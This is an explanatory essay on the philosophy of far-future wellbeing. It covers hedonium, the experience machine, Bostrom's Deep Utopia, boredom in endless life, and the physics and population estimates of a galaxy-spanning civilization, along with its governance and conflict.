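Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, argues that reversed stories like De Brigard's also suffer from status quo bias, which in their case favours the machine. He tried to remove this bias with a story about a stranger who has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Most of the stranger's best experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one of the two for the rest of his life. Asked what would be best for the stranger himself, ignoring everybody else, 55% of participants chose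 the machine.

*The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports experimental evidence against the claim, sometimes made by philosophers, that their training protects them from such biases. It also mentions people who would refuse the machine themselves but advise a stranger to enter it permanently, which is hard to explain if they think life in the machine is simply worse.

These results make it much harder to treat Nozick's story as a decisive refutation of hedonism. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) describes how hedonists use them to deny that most people share Nozick's intuition. But a nearly even split doesn't support hedonism either. If 45% of people still choose reality for a stranger when the machine has been more enjoyable, many of them probably think something besides pleasure is good for him.

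A cleaner test would compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and the other simulated, so that neither pleasure nor fear of change would favour either life. Anyone who thinks the real life is even slightly better for the person living it rejects strict hedonism, as does anyone who pities the mathematician with the faulty proof. But the test wouldn't show how much reality matters, because a person might prefer the real life only when both are equally pleasant, and give it up for slightly more pleasure.

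That difference in weight matters greatly for the choice between hedonium and other futures, because the gap in pleasure could be enormous. Nozick's machine is also much less extreme than hedonium. Someone inside it still seems to have friends, projects and a past, whereas hedonium might lack even the illusion of them. So a person could happily enter the machine and still see no value in a galaxy of featureless pleasure.

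### Two civilizations and three accounts of wellbeing

Suppose a technologically mature civilization must choose how to use a fixed supply of energy. It can make hedonium, if suitable hardware can feel anything, or support people who are happy and knowledgeable, love one another and pursue difficult goals. Each account of wellbeing leads to a different verdict, and Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a mistake about wellbeing here could be morally catastrophic.

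| Account of wellbeing | Hedonium | Striving, knowledgeable and happy people |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | The best possible use of the energy | A near-total loss if hedonium is far more efficient |
| Objective list, with pleasure as one item to add up | Possibly still the best, if it contains enough pleasure | Good, but perhaps much less good than hedonium |
| Objective list, where pleasure needs other goods to count for much | A near-total loss | Close to the best |
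| Preference satisfaction | Little or no value if it wants nothing | Good, though ambitious people often fail to get what they want |

If hedonism is true and hedonium produces a thousand times as much pleasure per joule as a happy person does, a civilization of happy people achieves only 0.1% of the value it could have. Its members could be delighted with their lives and never realize this.

Objective list theorists might also favor hedonium, because nearly all of them put pleasure on the list. Suppose that a joule used to support the striving people produces 1 unit of pleasure and 9 units of knowledge, love and achievement, while a joule used for hedonium produces 1,000 units of pleasure and nothing else. Anyone who adds up the goods gets 10 for the first joule and 1,000 for the second, and so should value the second 100 times as much. To count hedonium as a near-total loss, objective list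 theorists must think that the value of each good depends on the others. For example, they might multiply the pleasure by the other goods, which gives 1 × 9 = 9 for the striving people and 1,000 × 0 = 0 for hedonium.

Multiplying has some appeal because many people think that delight in a friend's success is worth more than equally strong delight caused by an electrode. This suggests that the value of pleasure depends partly on what it is about. The commentary on Bostrom's Letter at the site Qualia Computing rejects this completely. It attributes to Yudkowsky's Fun Theory the "severe delusion" of finding value in the object of an experience and not in how the experience feels. Taken literally, the multiplying view is wrong, since it implies that relief from pain is worthless to a newborn baby who knows nothing and has achieved nothing. A more plausible version would give pleasure some value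 of its own, but then enough hedonium could again outweigh everything else unless that value has a ceiling.

On the preference account, hedonium's value depends on whether it has desires that can be satisfied. An engineer could give it one desire, to go on feeling as it does, and a simple version of the theory would then count it as a complete success. On that version, the engineer could do even better by leaving out the pleasure and making tiny minds whose only desire is for a switch to stay on. Someone who held this simple theory might therefore want a universe that a hedonist and an objective list theorist would both consider almost worthless. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* notes that the related term "utilitronium" can refer to whatever a utilitarian ultimately values, including satisfied preferences.

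Gradients of bliss would resolve only part of the conflict. Happy, capable people who can never feel bad would please someone who values achievement, and they would feel far more pleasure than people do now. But minds that notice things and make plans would still need energy that hedonium could turn into pleasure more efficiently. Pearce therefore suggests a compromise in which posthumans live with gradients of bliss on an island, or an archipelago, and hedonium fills the rest of the reachable universe. He expects that most people who dislike hedonium won't care what happens to matter they will never visit, just as they wouldn't care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon.

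This might well keep the peace, because people usually care most about what happens near them. But the compromise favors hedonists. If the island uses a billionth of the resources, they lose almost nothing, while someone who thinks hedonium is worthless loses nearly everything the other resources could have supported.

An even division would be better for both sides. If value rises in proportion to resources, and each side would ideally use all of them in its own way, each gets half the value of its best feasible future. That is just enough for a mostly-great future in Moorhouse and MacAskill's sense, but far below the 90% they require for a eutopia. If the people who want tiny, easily satisfied minds also claimed an equal share, each group would get only a third.

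## Purpose when machines can do everything better

A civilization could use its resources to support striving, knowledgeable people instead of hedonium, but those people would need something to strive for, and technological maturity might leave them little. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do if humanity developed superintelligence safely and used it well. He compares them to a greyhound that has caught the mechanical lure and doesn't know what to do with it. Most of the book consists of lectures by a fictional, older Bostrom, and a dean ends the last lecture before he can reveal the meaning of life.

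### From good government to plastic minds

In *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Smith lists the five kinds of utopia that Bostrom discusses. Each removes a reason for effort that the previous one left.

| Kind of utopia | What has changed | What people no longer need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and culture | Society has much better laws and customs | Fight injustice and misrule |
| Post-scarcity | There is plenty for everyone, though people still work to make use of it | Worry about going without |
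| Post-work | Machines do all the jobs | Earn a living or support a family |
| Post-instrumental | Machines also do whatever people used to do for their own benefit | Brush their teeth, exercise or study |
| Plastic | People can reshape almost anything, including their own minds | Struggle with their moods, fears and limits |

Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes worried about the end of work. In a passage quoted in *A World of Views* (2014), he argued that evolution had shaped people to struggle for subsistence, so an end to the struggle would leave humankind "deprived of its traditional purpose". He expected people to become four to eight times richer within a century and to work very little. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom estimated that people now work perhaps 25% less than in Keynes's time. They have spent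 most of their extra wealth on consumption, much of it to keep up with their neighbours. A billionaire with a 200-metre yacht, for example, will want a longer one if another billionaire builds one of 210 metres. But this rivalry won't keep people working if machines do every job better and more cheaply, because nobody will pay for human labour.

Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". According to a review by the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom's remedy is a culture that teaches people to live well without employment, through hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation. Children and retired people already live without jobs, and few of us think their lives are pointless. They are imperfect evidence about a world without work, though, because a retired teacher can look back on forty years of useful work and a child can expect to do useful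 work later.

"Deep redundancy" begins when people don't need to do anything, even for themselves. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends building AI as tools that people use to solve particular problems, rather than as agents that make decisions for them. This might protect people's control over their lives, but it wouldn't prevent deep redundancy. A pill that keeps someone fit, for example, makes no decisions but still removes the main reason to exercise.

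### Exercise and parenting

Suppose a woman runs to stay healthy, improve her mood and become more disciplined. She also likes the park at dawn and the friend who runs with her. In a post-instrumental utopia, tiny robots could condition her body while she slept. In a plastic utopia, she could also adjust her mood and discipline directly. She could enjoy the park and her friend's company while sitting on a bench. She would have a reason to keep running only if she or her friend liked running itself.

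Studying would remain necessary for longer. Bostrom told Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that a machine that put a skill directly into someone's brain would have to read millions, billions or even trillions of synapses, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging other memories or altering the person's character too much. He thinks this is a task for mature superintelligence, and until that exists, people will still have to read a book to understand it.

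Parenting seems safer than either, since few parents think of their children as a way to get something else. But as Ginevra Davis explains in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Bostrom argues that if an AI nanny were better for a child in every respect, and had all the right flaws, parents who insisted on raising the child themselves would be doing the child some harm.

Bi replied that most parents still wouldn't hand over the whole role, and Bostrom agreed that relationships are among the sources of purpose more likely to survive. Even if a robot could replace a father without anyone noticing, the child would lose her relationship with him and believe something false about her family. This is a good reason not to replace a father whom a child already loves, but a much weaker reason not to let a machine raise a newborn. If a machine raised a child from birth, her existing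 relationship would be with the machine, and the same argument would count against returning her to her parents. Parents who want to raise a newborn themselves need a further reason, such as the value of starting a family with their own child.

### What Bostrom would put back

Bostrom starts his answer with pleasure. He told Clearer Thinking that it is intellectually uninteresting but might be the single most important thing in utopia. Pleasure would mean that nobody had to suffer from a lack of purpose, but it wouldn't give anyone anything to do.

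Bostrom then adds what he calls "experience texture", meaning that people take pleasure in beauty, truth or goodness. This should satisfy those who think that delight needs a worthy object, but such objects might run out. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, Bostrom isn't sure whether someone who lived for a billion years would exhaust all possible art, and suggests that people could learn to enjoy finer and finer differences.

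People could also do things for their own sake. Alexander pictures an English aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays snooker and finishes the day with a Jane Austen novel. His life is pleasant and nobody considers it cheating, but little would go wrong if he did none of these things.

Bostrom therefore suggests artificial purposes. A golfer could carry the ball to each hole and drop it in, but her goal is to get it there with a club. In the same way, a utopian could decide to reach a mountain top on foot and without help from an AI. This brings back effort, skill and the chance of failure, but it doesn't make the climber useful, because nobody needed the climb.

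Bostrom looks to people's ties with others for purposes they haven't simply made up for themselves. If Anna wants Ben to be happy, and Ben wants her to write a speech for his wedding herself, then she has to write it, even if an AI could write a better one. Traditions can work the same way, because robots performing a community's rituals wouldn't keep its tradition alive.

Alexander finds the contrived versions of this a little gimmicky, as when one person vows to be sad unless another climbs Everest. They are also fragile in a plastic utopia. If Ben can edit his desires, he can instantly stop wanting the speech, and Anna's purpose lasts only as long as he chooses to keep wanting it. The wishes of the dead are more reliable because nobody can edit them. If a grandmother asked her descendants to remember her, only they can fulfil her wish.

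Bostrom also thinks people would start to notice "quiet values". He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but can't be seen while the sun is up. While there are children to save from disease, it would be odd to spend years giving one's life a beautiful shape or honouring one's ancestors in just the right way. Without such emergencies, it might be reasonable to care about these things far more. But a value that seems minor today might still be minor when there is nothing more urgent to care about.

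### Suits, Danaher and a life of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits defended a utopia of games long before Bostrom, in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The players have a goal that you can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient way to reach it, and the players accept the rules because they make the game possible.

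In Suits's utopia, machines supply everything instantly and computers store all knowledge. A man who enjoys carpentry builds a house anyway, and a scientist works on a question without looking up the answer. By Suits's definition both are playing games, because their obstacles are unnecessary. Nearly any kind of work could return as a game.

Suits himself imagined how such a society might fail. Its people decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that old scientific problems need solving again. Eventually they outlaw the computers and come to believe that their survival depends on the work.

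Chess gives some reason to be more hopeful. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and millions of people still play, though they know humanity doesn't depend on the result. But most of them are also needed at work or by their families, so chess doesn't show that people could be satisfied with games alone.

Alexander doubts that sport would stay exciting. If scientists could calculate from someone's genes and training exactly how much she could lift in two years, a weightlifting contest would mostly test who never missed a session. This is a serious problem for weightlifting but much less so for poker, because good poker players vary their play at random. Even complete knowledge of their brains and habits needn't reveal who will win.

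In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher compares two responses to automation. In a cyborg utopia, people merge with machines so that they can go on doing useful things. In a virtual utopia, they leave useful work to machines and devote themselves to games and other pursuits with low stakes. Danaher counts physical games such as football as virtual in this sense. He grants that the cyborg utopia would preserve more of what people value now, including achievements that matter outside a game. But he prefers the virtual utopia, because he thinks the cyborg one may be a long way off and could prolong the competitive pressures of working life.

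His preference looks even better under Bostrom's assumptions. Bostrom thinks that anyone who hoped to remain the best at some useful task would probably have to start changing early and change almost as fast as possible. Such a person might stay useful but lose the memories and friendships that made survival worth wanting. The virtual utopia avoids this. It also differs from Nozick's experience machine, because the players know they are playing and their opponents can be real. But it doesn't resolve Suits's worry, because some people will want their work to matter to someone outside the game.

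### Whether endless life must become boring

Even good games might become boring after ten thousand years. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that an endless life would have to become intolerably boring. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has used an elixir to stay 42 for three hundred years. She has grown cold and indifferent to everything, and she dies after refusing another dose.

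Williams thought that people have reason to go on living because of desires that carry them forward, such as the wish to finish a book or see their children grow up. He called these categorical desires. A wish for a comfortable bed is different, since it matters only if one is going to be alive anyway. His argument against immortality is a dilemma:

1. If Elina's character stays the same, then everything that could interest a person like her will eventually have happened.
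2. If her character changes so much that new things interest her, it isn't clear that the later life is one the earlier Elina had reason to want.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer answered the first part in 1994. Some pleasures satisfy only once, such as climbing a mountain just to prove that one can. Others, including music, food and sex, can be enjoyed again and again, as long as one doesn't have them too often. If a piece of music becomes fresh again after a year, 365 pieces are enough to hear a fresh one every evening forever. Bostrom makes the same point with tea, in a passage that Alexander quotes. He thinks that someone who drinks a little over two cups a day might enjoy the 162,330th, on their 200th birthday, as much as one from a century earlier.

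Tea is a weaker answer to Williams than music or love, because few people live in order to drink tea. An immortal might enjoy every cup and still have no categorical desires left, the kind that give someone a reason to go on living. Friendships and hard problems do give people such reasons, and Yudkowsky gives a mathematical argument that the hard problems won't run out.

The second part of the dilemma has the same weakness as Glannon's argument against living for two hundred years, since it would equally count against growing up. Williams would also have needed to show when boredom must begin, because if it begins only after a million years, his conclusion is no reason to refuse the first thousand.

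### What reviewers objected to

Hammerton enjoyed much of *Deep Utopia* but thought that Bostrom left its main question open. Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning. But a life with a hundred times the pleasure and no useful work could be far better than ours or slightly worse, depending on how much weight pleasure and meaning each get. Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't defend any way of weighing them.

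Hammerton's other main criticism is about meaning. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which redundant people can't do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating the good is also a way of being oriented towards it, and he develops a theory on which this could be enough. Hammerton accepts that the theory is plausible but says Bostrom hasn't systematically defended it against its rivals. A hospital visitor who loves the patients and a surgeon who cures them may both lead meaningful lives, but many people would think the surgeon's life was more meaningful.

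Several reviewers thought Bostrom was wrong to focus on beings so much like present-day humans. Davis calls it a fantasy that *Homo sapiens* would rule a solved universe with its old biology and desires, because people who lived to see such a world would want to change. Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, would rather know what far more capable beings would do there. He also thinks Bostrom's values are those of present-day Western academics, and notes that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants.

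Hanson is probably right that future values will surprise us, but posthumans could become redundant too. Even one with a mind the size of a planet would be redundant if another machine could do everything it wanted done, and do it better. If it cared about being useful, it would have the same problem as a human nurse or carpenter. People alive now also have a particular reason to care how humans would fare, since they may have to decide whether to become something else.

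The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that the world would be solved. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that evolution starts again as soon as some beings copy themselves and pass on traits that affect how many copies they make. Their numbers could grow exponentially, but resources would stay finite even for a civilization that expanded at almost the speed of light. If the population doubled every century, it would grow 1,024-fold between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year of expansion, while the volume of space within reach would grow only about eightfold. A superintelligence that wanted to turn a mountain into candy would have to compete with ten thousand others that had different plans for it.

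This competition would give the competitors plenty to do, but it would do less for ordinary humans, who couldn't compete with a superintelligence and would have to send another one in their place. They could end up poorer and still redundant. A world government could prevent the competition by limiting reproduction, although Schwitzgebel guesses that any such arrangement would be unstable.

Alexander was most interested in Bostrom's brief remark about zones where people suspend utopia. A climber who wants real danger could enter a region with no rescue robots. Alexander asks what should happen if she falls into a crevasse and shouts that she has changed her mind. He also imagines people forgetting that they live in utopia and spending a century as Napoleon. Napoleon's life requires soldiers who die at his command. Either they can feel, and they suffer to make someone else's century exciting,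 or they can't, and that person is living in something very like the experience machine.

### Editing the wish for purpose

In a plastic utopia, people who felt useless could alter their own minds so that it no longer bothered them. Bostrom calls this power "autopotency" (*New Book Summary*). A hedonist would consider the problem solved, and so would someone who holds the simplest preference theory, since a person who doesn't want a purpose loses nothing by lacking one.

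Bostrom doesn't think it is quite so easy, because he distinguishes boredom, a feeling that a technician could remove, from boringness, which is a property of the life itself. Peer has cured his boredom by making himself love table legs, but an observer could still find his life extremely boring.

Suppose a machine replaces a nurse, and on some objective list theory she loses 30 points of wellbeing because she feels useless and 10 because she no longer helps anyone. Editing her feelings would restore the 30 but not the 10, though more love or beauty in her life might outweigh that loss. Her patients are healthier in the machine's care. If she became a nurse because she wanted people to get well, she has what she wanted, and it would be strange for her to wish the machine gone.

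Machines may take over most jobs long before anyone can safely edit a brain. People would still have ordinary minds then, and many would want to feel needed. They would have to rely on leisure, games, friends and traditions, so the parts of Bostrom's answer that need no new technology are the most likely to matter to people alive today.

Once people could edit their own wishes, each person would have to decide which to keep. A widow could end her grief in an afternoon. A machine could tell her how each choice would feel and might predict her decision before she made it. She might still choose to mourn for a year, as her mother had done, and no machine could do that for her.

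## The argument for a galaxy-scale blissful civilization, and whether physics allows it

The pleasures and purposes that Bostrom describes would fit on a single planet. Many people who write about the far future also care how many good lives there could be, and some of them imagine a civilization spanning the galaxy. The argument below is a reconstruction from their claims, and none of them states it in exactly this form.

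1. Lives far better than any human life today are possible.
2. A technologically mature civilization could spread through the galaxy.
3. That civilization could support a vast number of these lives.
4. An outcome is better if it contains more of these lives.
5. The chance of such an outcome is large enough to matter.
6. So a galaxy of blissful lives would be among the best futures open to humanity, and its possibility should affect what people do now.

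Bostrom and Carlsmith argue that far better lives are possible. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilization could spread through space, though their question was why nobody has seen any aliens, not what a good future would be. Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* estimates how many people could live among the stars and what this implies for a utilitarian who thinks more good lives are better. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) describes descendants who settle much of the accessible universe in astronomical numbers. It lists Bostrom, Ord, Greaves and MacAskill among the recent proponents of longtermism, roughly the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Longtermists who have a galactic civilization in mind must also think it has a real chance of happening.

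Someone could doubt that this future is valuable or likely and still agree that it is physically possible. Fairly simple arithmetic can test whether a civilization could spread across the galaxy and estimate how many people it could support.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do deliberately anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task without human help. An acorn already builds a large structure out of air, water and soil, so the first assumption allows for machines that copy themselves. The second means that machines can do a job of any size if they have enough energy and time.

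The machines would start on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. The panels would power mines and a launcher that throws material into orbit, where factories would turn it into thin mirrors and solar collectors. The collectors would beam energy back to Mercury to speed up the mining. Eventually they would form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors that captures most of the Sun's output of 3.8×10²⁶ watts.

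A rough calculation shows why this could be quick. At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this becomes useful power and that a tenth of that power, or 0.3 gigawatts, lifts material into space. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the launcher could lift 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. If half of that becomes collectors weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the first square kilometre will have produced about 670 more. Six of these five-year cycles would produce enough collectors to cover a complete sphere around the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, the job takes 31 years, and most of the planet is dismantled in the last four. Even if each cycle multiplied the collectors by only ten, it would take 85 years.

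Heat is a bigger problem for this timetable than slow growth. Lifting all of Mercury takes about 1.8×10³⁰ joules, and on these assumptions another nine times as much energy goes into processing the rock or is lost. If all of that extra energy became heat on the planet, and the planet's shrinking surface radiated it away at about 700°C, the work would take around 200,000 years. Engineers could avoid much of this delay by processing the rock in orbit, where the heat could escape from a far larger area. Thirty-one years is probably too optimistic, but the argument would hold even if the work took 200,000 years.

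### Launching the probes

The swarm's energy would launch small probes, each carrying a machine that can build copies of itself from an asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg assume this machine weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They also repeat their calculations for a 500-tonne machine, based on a cautious design from 1980. Launchers near the Sun would accelerate the probes, so they would need fuel only to stop.

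| Rocket for stopping | Launch speed | Probe mass with 30 g payload | Galaxies in reach | Solar output needed to reach them all | Same, with 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

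Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a future president of the solar system announcing, "Everyone turn off their virtual reality sets for six hours, we're colonising the universe!" They want to show that a civilization with the energy of even one star would have enough to colonize the universe, though they don't expect anyone to do it this way.

They name rocket efficiency and dust as the weakest parts of the design. The mass of a probe depends on the relativistic rocket equation,

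*v*/*c* = tanh(*I* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁))

where *v* is the speed the probe must lose, *c* the speed of light, *m*₀ its mass before braking, *m*₁ its mass afterwards, and *I* the effective speed of the exhaust as a fraction of light speed. For fission, *I* is about 0.04, so stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light takes 31 tonnes of rocket. If the fuel released half as much energy, the probe would weigh about 9,600 tonnes. Launching all the fission probes would then take nearly six days instead of half an hour, which is still very little.

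Dust is more dangerous to faster probes. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the force of a grenade, so Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 probes to each galaxy in the hope that one arrives. The number required grows exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much dust, the most distant galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes each, and they say that leaving our local group of galaxies would become difficult. Slower probes can survive larger grains, so a civilization willing to travel more slowly could cope with much more dust. They estimate that at 80% of light speed or less, each galaxy needs fewer than two probes, which implies fewer than about a thousand with ten times the dust.

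Spreading through the Milky Way alone is easier in most ways, because the distances are far shorter and the probes can go slower, although there is much more dust between stars than between galaxies. A civilization could cross the galaxy at 1% of light speed in about ten million years. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, treats the Voyager probes, which have left the solar system, as evidence that travel between the stars is feasible. This evidence is weak, because Voyager 1 would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star and has no means of stopping or building anything there.

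If spreading is this easy, it is odd that nobody has reached us. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a civilization travelling at half the speed of light could have arrived from any of 2.6 million galaxies if it had set out two billion years ago. Perhaps intelligent life is extremely rare, or some unknown obstacle stops everyone. Suppose a person is 80% confident that expansion is possible, thinks there is an even chance that civilizations are common, and assumes that if both were true, one would have arrived by now. Since none has, her confidence in expansion should fall to 67%. If she had been 90% sure that civilizations are common, it should fall to 29%. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that any obstacle could stop every technology that every species might invent. This is a good reason to think that intelligent life is rare, but the absence of visitors is still the best evidence that expansion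 is harder than their design suggests.

Easy expansion is also a risk, because a tyrant could use the same launchers as a blissful civilization. Only one group needs to want to expand, and Armstrong and Sandberg's list of possible groups includes religious movements, criminals on the run and rulers who send out "police probes" so that nobody can escape them.

### How far a civilization could reach

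The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light leaving Earth now can never reach the more distant ones. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) uses the term "affectable universe" for the region that something leaving Earth now could reach or influence. It extends 16.5 billion light years from Earth and contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those we can observe. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes reach only 4.1 billion galaxies, mainly because the probes slow down as space expands and because the estimate counts only bright galaxies. A civilization travelling at a steady 10% of light speed could reach a tenth as far as light in every direction, so it would get only a thousandth of the 20 billion galaxies, about 20 million.

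The affectable universe is shrinking by about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion. Waiting 50 million years would put only about 1% of it out of reach. Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success, or the quality of what people build, by more than one part in five billion. Bostrom, whose *Astronomical Waste* is named for the losses from delay, also concluded that safety matters far more than speed.

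All these distances depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, staying constant. If it weakened enough, there might be no limit on how many galaxies a civilization could reach. If it grew stronger, it could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms. The argument about our own galaxy depends less on this assumption, because gravity will hold the Milky Way together unless dark energy grows that strong.

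### How many people the Milky Way could hold

The stars of the Milky Way give off about 4×10³⁷ watts. The population this could support depends on how much of the light people use and how much power each person needs.

| | Biological people | Digital people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of starlight used | All of it | 1% |
| Power for each person | 18 million watts | 20 watts |
| People alive at once | About 2×10³⁰ | About 2×10³⁴ |

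The figure of 18 million watts per person is based on the Earth, which intercepts about 2×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and which Newberry assumes can support 11 billion people over the long run. Most of that light falls on oceans, deserts and clouds and produces no food for people, so a space habitat could use sunlight far more efficiently. Newberry puts the biological population of the galaxy at 10²⁵, which appears to be a slip. His estimate of 2×10¹⁹ people for each star like the Sun, multiplied by the 10¹¹ stars he assumes, gives 2×10³⁰.

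Biological people also need somewhere to live, though, and this may limit their number more than energy does. If builders took apart Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars and shared the material among 2×10¹⁹ people, each would get about 550 tonnes for a home, soil, air and protection from radiation. That might be just enough, but it would use up the Earth. In his 2003 essay, Bostrom much more cautiously assumed ten billion people per star, or 10²¹ for the Milky Way, which is still more than a hundred billion times today's population.

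Newberry assumes that a computer could run a digital person on 20 watts, the same power as a human brain uses. The power can also be estimated from the computation required. In a 2020 investigation for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Carlsmith concluded that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. If hardware performs 10¹² operations a second for each watt, such a mind needs 1,000 watts, and the same starlight supports only 4×10³² people. Running each mind on 20 watts would require hardware fifty times as efficient.

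Bostrom's assumptions give fifty times as many digital people as the table. He assumed that machinery around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷, which gives 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁶ in the Milky Way. His figure is higher because he used all the starlight instead of 1%, though he also gave each mind about 38 watts instead of 20. In his essay, he applied the calculation to the Virgo Supercluster, which has about 10¹³ stars, and arrived at 10³⁸.

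The number of people who would ever live also depends on how long the civilization lasts. Newberry assumes an average of 2.5 trillion years for a galactic civilization and estimates that the Milky Way could support about 10⁴⁵ digital lives of a century each. But starlight would run out long before then. According to Ord, less than 0.1% of the mass of stars will ever become light. For 10¹¹ stars with half the Sun's mass on average, that would sustain the galaxy's present brightness for only about seven billion years, reducing the total to around 10⁴² lives. A civilization could get more energy by dropping matter into black holes, which turns 5.7% of the matter's mass into light as it falls in.

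A galactic civilization might also gain by waiting to use its energy. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is getting colder. Ord calculates that the same energy could in principle power a trillion times as much computation if it were used 500 billion years from now. Other researchers have questioned the benefit, and nobody knows whether hardware could work at such temperatures.

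All these estimates are for minds about the size of ours, but the argument is about lives far better than ours. If a posthuman needed a thousand times as much power as a human brain, the Milky Way could still hold 2×10³¹ of them, instead of 2×10³⁴. So the claim that a galaxy could support vast numbers of people is robust, even though the estimates here range from 10²¹ to 10³⁶.

### Whether digital minds would be conscious

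The higher estimates also assume that a mind running on a computer can feel something. If it can't, a galaxy of digital people would contain no bliss.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that such minds could feel. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. She behaves as she always did and says that she feels fine. If chips can't support experience, either her experience vanishes when the surgeons replace one particular neuron, or it fades while she still sincerely says that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe.

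His argument works only if a chip can copy everything about a neuron that matters for experience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that this may be impossible, because consciousness might depend on our nature as living organisms. A neuron is a cell that must keep itself alive, and much of what a brain does is regulate a body that could die. A computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything, and nobody has shown that experience is different, though Seth doesn't claim to have proved that computers can't feel.

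Existing tests can't settle the disagreement. In 2025, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a method for judging AI systems by features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a "global workspace" that makes information available throughout the system. The method rests on the working assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which Seth doubts. In January 2026, the research group Rethink Priorities combined a wide range of theories and found that the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively. Those models are very different from a detailed copy of a human brain, so the result provides little evidence about the minds that might fill a galaxy.

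A civilization can't reduce this risk by making more digital minds. If one copied brain on a chip feels nothing, the other 2×10³⁴ probably feel nothing either. It could instead give half its energy to biological people. It would then lose only half the digital population if computers can feel, and would still have some happy people if they can't. This would be sensible for anyone who is unsure, but the first settlers would have to choose it before they sent out their probes, which might otherwise repeat the same mistake at every star.

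### Government at the speed of light

The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across. A settlement 10,000 light years from the capital would wait 20,000 years for a reply to a question, longer than the time since people began farming. No parliament or court could work with such delays. A speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast said that people will eventually be so dispersed that "you can't coordinate", and that we might want to decide beforehand what should be true for all our descendants.

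The settlers could write these decisions into the probes. In many older models of expansion, colonists hop from star to star over hundreds of generations, and their values could change along the way. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes go almost straight to their destinations, so two or three generations of copying could reach nearly every star. Selection can change little in three generations, which weakens Schwitzgebel's argument that evolution would start again and ruin a solved world, but only for the expansion itself. After the probes arrive, the settlements would have billions of years to change, and Ord warns that their values might drift so far that something very different replaces the original civilization.

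Fixing the values in advance would prevent some of this drift, but it would also make early mistakes permanent. If the founders wrongly believed that only pleasure matters, or that silicon can feel, a settlement that discovered the error might be unable to correct it. The founders could instead fix only a few rules, such as bans on torture and on attacking other settlements. But each star system would then need an enforcer whom nobody outside could supervise.

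### War between settlements

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expanding into space would make humanity less safe. Anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it, and settlements on different worlds would be armed rivals without a common government. Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, extended this argument to the galaxy in 2018. Settlers would evolve into different species with different values. They could not understand one another well and would have no shared authority to appeal to, so each would fear attack and have a reason to attack first.

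Sandberg thinks distance often favours the defender. A missile fired at a settlement on Mars would take months to arrive, and the settlers could use that time to move. War is more dangerous in orbit around the Earth, where everything is close together and moves fast. He expects space to be safe from war at some scales and not at others. At the largest scale, the expansion of the universe eventually carries groups of galaxies so far apart that they can't reach one another.

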